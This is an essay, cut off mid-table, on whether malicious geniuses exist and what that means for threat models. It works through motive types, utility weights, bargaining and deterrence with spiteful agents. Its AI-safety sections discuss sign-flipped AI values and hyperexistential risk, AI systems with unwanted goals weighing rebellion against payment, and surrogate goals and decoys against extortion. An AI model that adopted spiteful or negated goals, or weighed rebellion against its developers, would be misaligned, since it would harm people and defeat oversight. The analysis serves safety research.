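# Do malicious geniuses exist, and what does the answer mean for threats from powerful agents?

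## What malice is and what a threat model asks

A malicious genius is an agent of great ability who wants other people to come to harm. Such figures are common in fiction, and analysts of terrorism, engineered disease and artificial intelligence also consider them when they ask what would happen if someone with a leading scientist's skills tried to kill as many people as possible. Whether any exist is a question of fact, but the answer depends on what counts as malice, because most people who do harm want something other than the harm itself.

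Malice here means wanting another's harm for its own sake. Instrumental harm is harm that serves a further aim, such as money, power or a cause. Suppose two men each plan to break into the same house. One is a thief who wants the money in the desk, and he would go home if the owner met him at the gate with a larger sum. The other is an enemy of the owner who acts from malice. He would turn the money down, and he would spend his own to see the owner hurt. The same lock may still keep both men out.

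### Six kinds of harmful agent

A rough test for telling the two apart is whether the agent would still want the victim to suffer if he could get everything else he wants without that suffering.

A selfish agent gives no weight, for or against, to what happens to others, and he hurts them when he gains from it. Selfishness can cause great harm. King Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo as a private enterprise and enslaved its people to collect rubber. *The Three Kinds of Evil*, a forum essay that sorts notorious people by motive, attributes between one and ten million deaths to his rule and gives profit as the reason. The essay traces even the regime's most infamous atrocity, the severing of hands, to a scheme to save bullets that required soldiers to cut off a right hand for each man they killed.

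An indifferent agent pursues a goal that has nothing to do with people, and unlike a selfish person, it need not care about its own welfare either. The standard example is an AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. According to a post on Econlib, such a system does not hate anyone, but human bodies contain atoms that it could turn into paperclips, so leaving people alive would mean making fewer of them.

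Ideological agents harm people for a cause. Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, hoped to set off a revolution against a government he thought despotic. On this reading, he would have had what he wanted if the revolution had come without the bomb. But when a doctrine calls for the destruction of a people, their death is part of the goal, and the cause is harder to distinguish from malice.

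The aggrieved agent wants revenge. A dismissed employee who wipes his old firm's records gains nothing by it, and an apology or a job elsewhere might not satisfy him, because he wants the firm to suffer. The harm is therefore an end in itself, but a limited one, since he has a particular target and a reason, and he may be kind to everyone else.

It is debatable whether a sadist, who enjoys other people's pain, is malicious or selfish. A torturer who acts for the thrill could be seen as a selfish agent with an unusual taste, whose real goal is his own pleasure. But the thrill comes from believing that somebody is suffering, and it would be odd to feel it without already wanting the suffering. In practice, sadism differs from other malice because the sadist needs to be present. A convincing fake might satisfy him, and he has little interest in deaths he never hears of.

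The last kind of agent is purely malicious and wants harm for its own sake, not for enjoyment, revenge or profit. An example would be someone who secretly spends his savings to ruin a stranger, knowing he will never learn whether it worked. Real examples are much harder to find than invented ones.

Three of the six want harm as an end: the aggrieved within limits, the sadistic on most readings, and the purely malicious without qualification. The selfish and the indifferent do not, and the ideological usually do not. *The Three Kinds of Evil* uses a coarser division into hedonistic, instrumental and righteous evil, with righteous evil covering everyone who believes he is doing right. This groups McVeigh with Elliot Rodger, who killed to punish women for rejecting him. The grouping is useful for some purposes, since both men thought themselves justified, but it hides the fact that Rodger wanted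 his victims to suffer, while McVeigh's stated aim was for a government to fall.

Conduct alone often doesn't show whether an agent believes in the harm it does or uses it as a means to something else. The essay's best illustration is a pair of American segregationists. Senator James Eastland of Mississippi blocked more than a hundred civil rights measures, and in 1978, when supporting segregation already lost votes, he said he regretted nothing. Governor George Wallace of Alabama had first run for the office with the support of the NAACP, the main civil rights organisation, and lost. He then became the loudest segregationist in the country, and he dropped the position once it stopped winning votes. While both were in power, the difference between them would have mattered little to a Black citizen of either state, but it showed when the incentives changed. The essay concludes that incentives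 can dissuade those who use harm as a means, while believers have to be persuaded, which takes much effort. Its classification of the two men is one writer's judgment from public records, and Wallace's later change of course also fits a sincere change of heart.

### Schopenhauer's three motives

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer gave the classical statement of the distinction in *On the Basis of Morality*, in the first half of the nineteenth century. He held that all human action comes from three motives: the desire for one's own good (egoism), the desire for another's suffering (malice), and the desire for another's good (compassion).

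Schopenhauer expressed the difference between egoism and malice in two maxims. The egoist's, at its worst, is to help nobody and to injure everybody if that brings an advantage. The malicious person's is to injure everybody as far as he can. Only the condition of advantage separates them, and Schopenhauer thought it mattered a great deal. An egoist may commit any crime, but the pain he causes is incidental to his aim. Schopenhauer still did not consider egoism mild. He wrote that many a man would kill another merely to grease his boots with the victim's fat, and then wondered whether this was really an exaggeration.

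Schopenhauer thought malice was as useless to the self as compassion. Both are desires to change someone else's condition, but malice is a desire to make it worse. He traced ill-will mainly to envy and everyday clashes between people's egoism. It can grow into pleasure in other people's misfortunes, and cruelty is that pleasure put into practice. Malice is therefore a matter of degree, and almost everyone has some. In a passage quoted in Philosophy Now's *Schopenhauer’s Compassionate Morality*, he describes the three motives as present in all people, in "different and incredibly unequal proportions". Psychologists now try to measure part of that variation as dark traits, the personality traits associated with harming others.

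Schopenhauer argued from observation and literature and counted nothing, so he helps define malice but is a poor guide to how common it is. He did warn that law and the need to keep a good name restrain people as a muzzle restrains a wolf, so an orderly society will see fewer malicious acts than it contains malicious wishes. His list of three motives was meant for human beings, and an agent that wants only paperclips has none of them.

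### Utility functions and the weight on others

Economists and decision theorists express the same distinctions with numbers. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers summarize what the agent would choose. They need not stand for pleasure, and the agent does not have to calculate anything.

For an agent who deals with one other person, a simple utility function is:

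utility = own welfare + *a* × the other person's welfare

The weight *a* is how much the agent values one unit of another's welfare relative to one unit of its own. A positive *a* means the agent cares about the other person (Schopenhauer's compassion), zero means it is selfish, and a negative *a* means it is spiteful (Schopenhauer's malice).

Suppose a burglary would bring the burglar 10 units of welfare and the householder would lose 50. A burglar who gives the householder's welfare half the weight of his own values the burglary at 10 − 25 = −15 and stays at home. A selfish burglar, who gives it a weight of zero, values the burglary at 10 and goes. A spiteful burglar, who gives it a weight of minus one half, values the burglary at 10 + 25 = 35, and most of that value comes from the householder's loss. Now suppose there is nothing to steal, so the break-in would leave the burglar 5 units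 worse off, but the householder would still lose 50. The selfish burglar values it at −5 and stays at home, while the spiteful burglar values it at −5 + 25 = 20 and goes anyway. This is spite in the strict sense, which means accepting a loss oneself in order to make someone else worse off.

The weight does not have to be large. In the second case, any weight below minus one tenth is enough to make the man go out. If the same 5 units of trouble could destroy 5,000 units of other people's welfare, the threshold would be only minus one thousandth. The calculation leaves out the fear of prison and the disgust that real people also feel. But it shows that the less trouble it takes to do harm, the less ill-will a person needs to do it, which can be easy to miss when people talk about monsters.

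A single weight on others' welfare is a simplification. Most people have many weights, high for their children and perhaps below zero for a rival, and the aggrieved agent has a strongly negative weight on a few people. The indifferent agent does not fit the formula, since its utility may depend on paperclips and not on anyone's welfare, including its own. The most extreme case is an agent with a negated utility function, which is another agent's utility function multiplied by minus one, so the victim's best outcomes are the worst for this agent. Such an agent has no interests apart from the victim's losses, so the victim has very little to bargain with or to deter it with.

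### Capability and intent

A threat model states who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what needs protection. The term is common in computer security, where the Threat Modeling Manifesto, in *What is threat modeling?*, reduces the exercise to four questions: what the team is building, how it could fail, what the remedy is, and whether the work was thorough enough. None of them is about the attacker's motives. Leaving motives out is often reasonable for a flaw in a program, because the repair is the same whoever might exploit the flaw. It is less reasonable when the defender cannot close every opening and has to guess which ones somebody would want to use.

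The older rule in defence circles puts the attacker at the centre. Helen Greenhough, a doctoral student at Imperial College who had worked as a defence analyst, went looking for its origin. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper on disarmament by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it as a quasi-formula:

threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

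Because the two terms multiply, the product is zero if either of them is. By this rule, a state that wants war but has no weapons poses no threat, and neither does a heavily armed friend. Singer was interested in removing the weapons, and proposed that the powers hand them over to the United Nations. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat instead went away because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell, while the weapons remained. "Zero" seems too strong for that outcome, since a later government with those weapons could form intentions of its own.

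Analysts now usually shorten the formula to "threat equals capability times intent", which leaves out Singer's references to perception and estimates. An analyst can count missiles but has to infer intent, and because the formula multiplies the two, a bad guess about intent distorts the whole threat estimate.

In the official American version, the Department of Homeland Security's risk lexicon (DHS 2010), an adversary may intend harm without being capable of it, while a threat has both intent and capability. The lexicon defines adversary intent as the desire or design to carry out a type of attack or to attack a type of target. This definition does not mention motive. A gang that shuts down a hospital's computers for ransom and a man who shuts them down to kill patients have the same intent, since each means to carry out the same attack on the same target. Intent in the rule is therefore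 much broader than malice, and a high score for it does not show that anyone wants harm as an end.

The lexicon's categories also fit the indifferent agent poorly. It distinguishes threats, which someone directs at a target, from undirected hazards such as storms or leaking tanks. It also distinguishes adaptive risks, where people change their behaviour in response to defences, from non-adaptive ones. Terrorists fit the first category in each pair and storms the second. A capable machine whose goal was to make paperclips would bear no one ill will, yet it would adapt to get around obstacles. The lexicon has no category for this combination, and the department had no particular reason to include one in 2010.

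Later versions of the rule add terms. *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, a paper by Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart of the American research organisation MITRE, describes an attacker by levels of capability, intent and targeting, and notes that many adversaries show a mixture of levels. Under any rule that multiplies such terms, the worst case is an agent who scores high on all of them, such as a malicious genius. But a world may contain plenty of capable people and plenty of hateful ones without containing many who are both.

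The number of malicious geniuses depends on how often ability and malice occur in the same person. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in a thousand has the ability to cause a catastrophe and one in a thousand would want to. If the two qualities are independent, one person in a million has both, or about 8,000 in a population of eight billion. If every able person were malicious, there would be 8 million. If no able person were malicious, there would be none. The number therefore depends less on how common malice is in general than on how common it is among the able, and on how much ability a catastrophe takes.

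Writers have drawn four conclusions from this. The first is that malicious geniuses are too rare to matter, because brilliance and the wish to cause mass harm seldom occur in the same person. The second is that this rarity protects people only while mass harm takes skill, so a technology that supplies the skill removes the protection. The third is that the danger lies in malicious people who hold power, because a ruler can command abilities he does not have himself. The fourth is that a powerful AI system need not be malicious to be dangerous, since an indifferent system with enough capability could do as much damage as a hateful one.

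## How an agent with a negated utility function differs from a selfish one

Suppose two agents, A and B, disagree over something both want. They can make a deal and take 50 units each, or they can fight, which destroys much of the value and leaves each with 20. B's utility is its own payoff plus *a* times A's payoff, so B values the two options like this:

deal = 50 + 50*a*

fight = 20 + 20*a*

B prefers the deal by 30(1 + *a*), where *a* is the weight B gives to what A gets. A selfish B, whose weight is zero, prefers the deal by 30. If the weight is −0.5, B dislikes seeing A get 50 but likes getting 50 itself more, so it still prefers the deal by 15. At −1, B is indifferent. Below −1, it fights, even though it gets 30 units less than it would from the deal.

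Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, used a formula of this kind to explain how people bargain over small sums in laboratories. He assumed that the weight always lies between −1 and 1, so nobody cares more about an opponent's payoff than about their own. On that assumption B always takes the even split, though the weight he settled on for the most spiteful fifth of players was −0.9, close to the lower limit.

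An agent with a negated utility function lies well outside that range. *How Much Does Users' Psychology Matter in Engineering Mean-Field-Type Games* (2017) gives each player one weight for its own profit and another for everyone else's. A malicious player, such as someone jamming a network, puts zero weight on its own profit and wants only to minimize the others'. In the dispute above, a malicious B values the deal at −50 and the fight at −20, so it would fight even if the fight left it with nothing.

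### Whether A can buy B off

The even split is only one possible deal. If A and B can divide the 100 units however they like, A can offer B a larger share to keep the peace. Let A keep *x*, so that B gets 100 − *x*. B accepts when

100 − *x* + *ax* ≥ 20 + 20*a*

and the most that A can keep is therefore (80 − 20*a*) / (1 − *a*).

| B's weight on A's payoff (*a*) | Even split or fight? | Most that A can keep in a deal B accepts |
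|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | split | 80 |
| −0.5 | split | 60 |
| −1 | indifferent | 50 |
| −2 | fight | 40 |
| −10 | fight | about 25 |
| exact negation of A's utility | fight | 20 |

A can therefore avoid a fight with a spiteful B by giving it enough units, even when B's weight is far below −1. A has to give up more units the more spiteful B is, but A always ends up slightly better off than if they fought, because B still has some use for the extra units. The only exception is when B's utility function is the exact negation of A's. The most A could keep in a deal is then 20, which is also what A would have after a fight.

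A deal that both sides prefer to fighting must raise both A's utility and B's utility. If B's utility is A's multiplied by minus one, whatever raises one lowers the other, so no such deal exists, however much wealth they have to share. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game because the two utilities always add up to zero.

Conversely, if B prefers one option to another exactly when A prefers them the other way round, then B's utility must be A's times a negative number, plus a constant. The constant and the size of the multiplier only affect the scale of B's utility, so the game is zero-sum after rescaling. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, trace this claim to Luce and Raiffa in 1957 and prove a more general version than their predecessors did.

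For agent B's utility function to be the negation of agent A's, their preferences must be opposed over gambles as well as over certain outcomes. Suppose a war can end in A's victory, a truce, or B's victory. A values these at 10, 6 and 0, and B values them at 0, 6 and 10, so they rank the outcomes in opposite orders. But if each side has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth 5 to each of them and the truce is worth 6, so both prefer the truce. Now give B the exact negation of A's utility, with 10 added to avoid minus signs. B then values the outcomes at 0, 4 and 10, and prefers fighting, which is still worth 5, to the truce. Enemies who rank outcomes in opposite orders can therefore often still agree to avoid a risk, but they can't both prefer to avoid it if one's utility is the exact negation of the other's.

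Such total opposition is unusual. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) notes that zero-sum games are a small part of all possible games, and that theorists have studied them so much because they are easier to solve. But a game can be zero-sum without malice. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a "degree of spite" from zero to one, which is the share of an opponent's payoff that a player subtracts from its own. When both players subtract all of it, each cares only about being ahead, and the game is zero-sum even though both still like money. In the dispute between A and B, two such players would be indifferent between 50 each and 20 each, since neither would be ahead.

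Milder spite can also ruin a bargain when there are more than two parties. In *On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents* (2018), a few traders on each side of a market can exchange two goods, and all of them could gain a great deal by doing so. In some examples there is no equilibrium with trade, because some traders also want others to do badly. This can happen whether they direct their spite at traders on the other side of the market or at a competitor on their own side. In the two-party case, A could at least state an amount and hand it over.

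Selfish and indifferent agents will also cooperate if offered enough of what they want, and some writers on AI safety want to make use of this. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that companies try to build AI systems that prefer a sure payment to a gamble on something larger. A system with unwanted goals would then cooperate, roughly, as long as it thought it was more likely to get paid than to succeed in a rebellion. The scheme fails for a system that is nearly certain to win. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* similarly suggests that developers grant some unintended wishes when doing so takes few resources, since refusing needlessly turns a cooperative situation into a hostile one. Neither scheme would work on an agent that only wanted A to lose, because A could offer it nothing except harm to A. A third party, though, could easily win its cooperation by hurting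 A.

### Deterrence and the scale of harm

Punishment deters a selfish agent by making the crime leave it worse off. Suppose a selfish B would gain 400 units from an attack but lose 1,000 from the effort and the expected prison sentence, so it doesn't attack. B doesn't care how many people the attack would hurt, so the same sentence deters a selfish attacker who would harm ten people and one who would harm a million, provided the gain is the same.

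For a spiteful agent the harm is itself a gain. If an attack costs B an amount *c* and does an amount of harm *h*, and B gets nothing else out of it, B goes ahead when

|*a*| × *h* > *c*

where |*a*| is the weight without its minus sign. Take a slight weight of −0.001 and the same cost of 1,000. An attack that does 100,000 units of harm is worth 100 to B, which is far too little. An attack that does 10 million units of harm is worth 10,000, ten times the cost. To deter it, the authorities would have to make the punishment ten times as bad, and there is a limit to what anyone can do to a single person, while the harm that person could do has a much higher limit.

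The formula gives odder results at larger scales. If B counts its own death as a loss of one life and each stranger's death as a gain of one ten-thousandth of a life, it would willingly die in any attack that killed more than 10,000 people. If B could kill all eight billion people alive, any weight above one eight-billionth would be enough. This implies that almost anyone with a trace of general ill will would die to kill everyone else, which is hard to believe.

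The fault probably lies in assuming that the weight applies equally to every unit of harm. Levine used this assumption for games with about ten dollars at stake, and wrote that it would obviously be unsuitable where the stakes were large. Suppose instead that B's satisfaction levels off at a million units of harm. With a weight of −0.001, B can then gain at most 1,000, so a punishment slightly worse than that deters it however much harm it could do. Or suppose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the number of deaths. Killing eight billion people would then please B only about two and a half times as much as killing 10,000.

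It seems plausible that people's desire to harm others levels off somewhat as the number of victims grows. Nobody can picture a million victims, and a man who hates mankind may still be fond of his sister, who would be among the dead. But this is a guess, because no experiment can offer people the chance to do harm on that scale. If even one person in many millions had a desire to harm that grew almost in proportion to the number of victims, it would be little comfort that most people's levels off.

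An AI system's negated utility function might not level off in this way. If designers wrote a function that added up everybody's welfare equally, its negation would too, and the billionth victim would count for as much as the first. The argument from scale is therefore weaker for people than for a machine whose values had this form. But if the original function levelled off, its negation would too.

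The weakest possible spite changes an agent's behaviour only when harming others does not reduce the agent's own payoff. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (2025) studies bidders who maximise their own payoff first, and reduce other people's payoffs only when doing so leaves their own unchanged. The auctions it considers have a main phase followed by a supplementary round. If the main phase has already allocated every item, a further bid can only raise what the other bidders pay. A selfish bidder is indifferent to placing that bid, but a bidder with even the slightest ill will places it. This is the case where *c* is zero in the inequality above, so any negative weight is enough.

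If agent B's utility function is the exact negation of A's, B has no welfare of its own to threaten, so it would avoid prison only because prison would stop it from hurting A. In principle, a third party could deter B by promising to more than compensate A for any attack. If an attack would lower A's utility by 30 units and the compensation would raise it by 50, attacking would leave A better off, so B has a reason not to attack. This wouldn't work if the attack killed A.

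### Where the two agents look alike

A malicious agent could behave much like a selfish one for a long time. Both need to stay alive and to have money, allies and freedom of movement, the malicious agent because it can do little harm otherwise. It might keep its promises for years, and even do its target a favour, if that left it in a better position later. We therefore learn little about what an agent wants resources for by watching it gather them.

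The difference shows once gathering more resources no longer helps. A selfish agent that has everything it wants can stop, and it will not sacrifice itself for anything. A malicious agent starts using its resources to do harm, and it will sacrifice its life if that does more damage than living on would. By then it may be too strong for anyone to respond. A capable malicious agent would also see that looking selfish makes other people willing to deal with it.

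Conversely, a selfish agent may have a reason to pretend to be malicious. In the same dispute, suppose A and B are about to take 50 each when B demands another 20 and threatens to fight if it doesn't get them. A selfish B would lose 30 by fighting, so A can safely refuse if it knows B is selfish. But if A thinks B would fight with probability *q*, A expects to lose 30*q* by refusing and 20 by giving in, so it should give in once *q* exceeds two thirds. A selfish B therefore gains if A thinks it is malicious.

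B can also pretend to be too spiteful. After the payment A has 30 and B has 70, but a truly spiteful B would still prefer to fight if 20 + 20*a* were greater than 70 + 30*a*, which is the case when *a* is below −5. If A believes B is that spiteful, A has no reason to pay, since B will fight anyway. B therefore has to seem spiteful enough to carry out the threat but selfish enough to stop when paid, which in this example means a value of *a* between −5 and −1.

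Pretending is also risky because A may call the bluff. A truly spiteful agent avoids this problem because it will fight without regret. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, describes spite as a commitment device, because other agents give way to one that they believe will accept large losses in a conflict. The paper also explains why spite makes conflict more likely. A spiteful agent minds the destruction of resources less when it also hurts its opponent, and enjoys victory more when the opponent ends up with less. But spite's advantage as a commitment device depends on other agents knowing about it. In the evolutionary models the paper cites, selection does not favour spiteful preferences when nobody can observe them.

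This creates a trade-off for anyone building an AI system to bargain on people's behalf. If rivals see that the system has no spite, they may offer it worse terms. Macé and colleagues consider this a real risk of making systems less spiteful, but they expect it to be small, partly because rivals may be unable to see the change or may already have made their commitments.

A different defence is to make threats harmless instead of preventing them. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) imagine that Alice wants Bob out of a local market. She tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves. Alice does not want to run the advertisements for their own sake. Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal by instructing it to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about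 her spending $100 against him. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. But if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

The method works only if the agent responds to the substitute threat as it would to the real one, and if Alice believes that it will. To test whether language models respond this way, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. They tried four ways of giving the models the surrogate goal. A plain written instruction did much worse than further training or a three-step procedure. In the three-step procedure, the model decides whether a scenario contains a substitute threat, rewrites any such threat as the ordinary one, and answers the rewritten version without seeing the original. This procedure also affected the models'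 other behaviour least.

Surrogate goals can make a selfish Alice harmless because she does not care whether Bob suffers, so long as her threat works. A malicious Alice wants him to suffer. Burning $100 would cost her as much as running the advertisements, but it would not harm Bob, so she would keep threatening to run the advertisements and would welcome an excuse to do so. Offering her the surrogate might therefore reveal whether she is selfish or malicious, unless a malicious Alice guessed the purpose and played along.

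### How hard malice is to specify

Malice towards people requires knowing what is bad for them. The complexity of a function can be measured by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it, which computer scientists call its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a program takes in a description of the world and gives a number for how good that world is by human standards. A programmer can get the exact opposite by adding an instruction to multiply the result by minus one, and the same instruction turns the malicious program back into the benevolent one. The two functions are therefore equally complex, give or take the few characters of that instruction.

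Human values seem very complex. People care about pain, freedom, friendship, fairness and much else, and nobody has managed to write down how they trade these off. If a complete account took 1,000 bits, which is surely far too few, someone who chose the bits by flipping coins would have one chance in 2 to the power of 1,000 of producing it, and about the same chance of producing its negation. A goal picked at random is therefore very unlikely to be either benevolent or malicious. It will probably have nothing to do with people, as with the AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips.

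Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an encyclopedia entry that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky last revised in 2017, uses this reasoning to separate two kinds of catastrophe. With most simple utility functions, a powerful system would rearrange the world in a way that merely killed everyone. Far fewer would lead to a worse outcome, in which people stay alive and suffer, because the system would have to single out the states of the world that people hate most. The entry calls the danger of this worse outcome a hyperexistential risk.

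But goals are not always random. If designers succeed in giving a system a full representation of human values, it already has nearly everything malice requires. In the entry's terms, a system that maximises the true human value function V is close in the space of designs to one that maximises −V. Engineers have already reversed the sign of a language model's objective by accident. A person who understands other people well also has most of what malice requires. The 2017 study of selfish and malicious players notes that empathy can serve an antipathetic response, in which one person feels pleasure at another's distress.

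Making a system malicious by accident is harder than the phrase "one sign away" can suggest. A complex system has many signs, and most errors that reverse one would leave the system broken or useless. It becomes malicious only if its ranking of outcomes is reversed and its planning still works. If an error also reversed the planning, so that the system chose whatever did worst by its new values, the two reversals would cancel out and its behaviour would not change.

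Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function, which is what it wants, and a planner, which is how it turns wants into actions. Any behaviour that fits a reward function R and a planner also fits the opposite reward −R and an opposite planner, because the two reversals cancel. The paper proves that the second pair is about as simple as the first, given a reasonable programming language, so a preference for simpler explanations cannot decide between them. To infer what an agent wants, even an observer who sees its every action needs some assumption about how rational it is.

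In ordinary life people make that assumption unconsciously. A nurse whose patients keep dying may be caring but bad at the job, or malicious and good at it. Evidence of great skill rules out the kinder reading, which is one reason harm done by a brilliant person looks more sinister than the same harm done by a fool. A nurse who fails at everything she attempts, in exactly the way that does most harm, would be very strange, so the proof does not show that such cases are hopeless. It shows that we can judge her strange only by relying on what we already know about people. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any realistic account of human wants and biases is highly complex, though they call this part of their case mostly qualitative.

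The complexity argument is weaker against cruelty than against an exact negation of human values, because an agent can be terrible without having all of −V as its goal. An agent that simply wanted people to be in pain would need an idea of pain and of people, but none of the finer points about friendship or fairness. This goal is much simpler than human values as a whole, so an agent is more likely to have it than to have exactly −V. It is still far more specific than most goals, and it still requires a system that represents what hurts.

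A system that holds human values is also vulnerable to extortion. It can work out which outcome is worst according to V, and threatening to bring about that outcome is the most effective way to extort it. Arbital notes that this could make the worst outcomes more likely. The extortionist might be entirely selfish, and might never have thought of those outcomes if no one had cared so much about avoiding them.

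The entry considers a decoy as a remedy for both problems. Designers would add a term W to the system's original values, V, so that the system considered something harmless the worst possible event, such as the existence of a sheet of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If the sign of the whole function then flipped, the system would fill the universe with these sheets, which would be as bad for people as filling it with paperclips, but no worse. An extortionist would threaten to print the sheets, much as Alice could threaten to burn her money. The entry rejects the idea because the system would notice that people would write such sheets only if its values mentioned them, which would give it a reason to leave W out of any successor it built. The decoy would also fail if an error flipped V but not W.

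A revised decoy would use some trivial event that was bound to happen now and then anyway, with a weight small enough that the system spent little effort on preventing it. The entry favors avoiding the problem by giving an early system a limited task and permission for only certain effects on the world, without a full account of human values. If people had to label bad outcomes for it, they could give the same label to everyone dying and to anything worse. Flipping the sign of such a system's goals would not make it pursue suffering, because it would lack the information needed to find the worst cases.

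Nearness in design is a weak argument by itself, as the entry concedes. A calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very close to one that gets −34, but nobody worries about it because engineers prevent the error. For ordinary catastrophes, designers have little choice but to rely on preventing errors, since any system powerful enough to save the world could also destroy it. The case for keeping designs further from malice is that the outcome would be so bad and the extra distance is achievable. The second claim is less clear. A reader commenting on the entry objects that learning what people value means comparing it with what they don't, so a system can't learn that people want to be free of pain without learning something about pain.

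### Values that refer to their holder

Negating a list of numbers is simple, but it is less clear what negation means for an agent that is part of the world it cares about. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gives the example of someone who wants people with values like his own to thrive and people with different values to suffer. After negation, he wants people like himself to suffer and the others to thrive, but his own values have also changed. If "like himself" refers to his old values, he wants his old friends to suffer. If it refers to his new values, he wants people who share those to suffer and his old friends to thrive.

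One answer is to specify whom A's utility function refers to before negating it. If the function assigns a number to every complete state of the world, with each person named, then its negation is unambiguous. This is enough for the dispute over 100 units, where the payoffs are assigned to A and B by name. But it assumes one of the two readings, and a real agent's values may not determine which is correct.

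Ngo also points out that the definitions become circular when one agent's utility depends on another's. Suppose that A's utility is its own welfare plus *k* times B's utility, and that B's utility is the negation of A's. Then A's utility equals its welfare minus *k* times A's own utility, which simplifies to its welfare divided by 1 + *k*. If A is fond of B and *k* is one half, A's utility is two thirds of its welfare. If A hates B and *k* is −1, the formula divides by zero. A's joy at B's misery deepens B's misery, which adds to A's joy, without end. No pair of utilities satisfies both definitions in this case unless A's welfare is zero.

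People may value revenge partly as a strategy, because a reputation for taking it protects them. Ngo suspects that in a more coherent agent, vengefulness would come mainly from how it makes decisions rather than from what it wants. Reversing such an agent's values would then leave its vengefulness in place. A malicious agent might still punish those who crossed it and honour truces with others for the same reasons as anyone else. The exception is the agent whose utility it negates, because no truce between them can help both.

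### Whether emptiness or suffering is worst

How an agent with a negated utility function would act depends on how the original function ranks a world full of suffering against an empty one. Suppose the original assigns 10 to a world where people thrive, −10 to one where they suffer, and 0 to one where nobody exists. The negated function ranks the world of suffering highest, so the agent would keep people alive in order to hurt them. If the original instead treats extinction as the worst outcome and assigns the three worlds 10, −5 and −10, the negated function ranks the empty world highest. The agent would then kill everyone, and the result for people would be much the same as with the paperclip maximizer.

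The original utility function might also count happiness and ignore suffering, so that its values never go below zero. The empty world and the suffering world then both get zero, and an agent with the negated function is indifferent between them. Such an agent would presumably bring about whichever took fewer resources, and extinction might well take fewer than keeping billions of people alive in misery. Adding the same number to every world's value changes none of these results. They depend on whether the original function ranks the empty world above or below the suffering one, or ranks them equally. People disagree about that ranking, since some think a life can be worse than no life and others think almost any life is worth having.

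The safeguard of giving death and everything worse a single label removes the information a negated system would need to prefer suffering, but it also removes that information from a system that works as intended. If the working system had to choose between everyone's death and something worse, it would have no reason to choose death. Another comment on the Arbital entry gives a smaller case, in which a patient in great pain begs to die and the system would have no reason to agree.

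## The view that brilliant malice is too rare to matter

Many writers think malicious geniuses are hardly worth worrying about. They argue that almost nobody wants harm for its own sake, that the few who do can rarely cause much of it, and that even a genius could not kill millions alone. The claim about motives is the oldest, and two eighteenth-century British philosophers put it most directly.

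### Butler and Hume on disinterested malice

The Anglican clergyman Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), argued that people do terrible things to each other mostly without ill will. They strongly desire money, honour and pleasure, and satisfy those desires at other people's expense. He thought that nobody loves injustice or treachery for its own sake, and that even the worst people would use innocent means if those were as easy and effective.

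Butler argued that even an envious man, who wants his neighbour to fail, wants this only as a way to become his neighbour's equal or superior. He also noted that people ruin their own health and fortunes all the time, and he took it for granted that they do not hate themselves. So the misery they cause others does not show that they hate others either.

Butler's denial of ill will has two gaps. First, he made an exception for "emulation and resentment", and dealt with resentment in a separate sermon. This is a large exception, because resentment is what moves the aggrieved agent. Second, he admitted that some people have almost no natural affection for others, but said that we should judge human nature by "the bulk of mankind" instead. That is reasonable in a sermon about what people are generally like, but much less reassuring in a threat model, where a handful of unusual people may be all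 that matters.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume reached a similar conclusion in his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* of 1751. He thought that even a selfish man out walking would rather tread on the pavement than on a stranger's gouty toes, and inferred that everyone prefers other people's happiness to their misery when nothing else is at stake. A wholly malicious creature would always have the opposite preference, much like an agent with a negated utility function. Hume doubted that any such person existed: "Absolute, unprovoked, disinterested malice has never, perhaps, place in any human breast".

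By "disinterested" Hume meant that the malice serves no interest of the person who feels it. He considered the Roman emperor Nero as a possible exception, but suggested that constant fear and resentment had made Nero cruel. Hume reasoned that if Nero had simply loved cruelty, he would always have preferred his brutal henchman Tigellinus to Seneca and Burrus, the advisers who restrained him. Nero relied on Seneca and Burrus early in his reign, but he later promoted Tigellinus and ordered Seneca to kill himself, so the example does not settle much.

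Neither philosopher counted malicious people, so Hume was right to hedge his claim with "perhaps". Schopenhauer described the same envy and resentment but called the result malice, so their disagreement is partly about words. Even if Hume was right about "unprovoked" malice, his claim doesn't rule out malice in people who feel that the whole world has wronged them. Hume mentions Timon of Athens, a man-hater who embraced the young politician Alcibiades because he foresaw that Alcibiades would bring great calamities on the people. Hume attributed this more to bad temper than to settled malice, but someone with Timon's temper and a powerful weapon would still be dangerous.

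### Pinker's shrinking fractions

The psychologist Steven Pinker's argument in *Enlightenment now* (2018) allows for the existence of malice. He starts with the proportion of people who want to commit mass murder, then narrows it to those who could make an effective cyber or biological weapon, those whose plans would succeed, and those whose success would end civilisation. The other successes, he argues, would be disasters at worst, "after which life goes on".

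Pinker gives no figures for these fractions. With invented ones, the argument works like this:

| Step | Fraction | Expected number left |
|---|---|---|
| everyone alive | | 8 billion |
| want to commit mass murder | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| could make an effective weapon | 1 in 1,000 | 80 |
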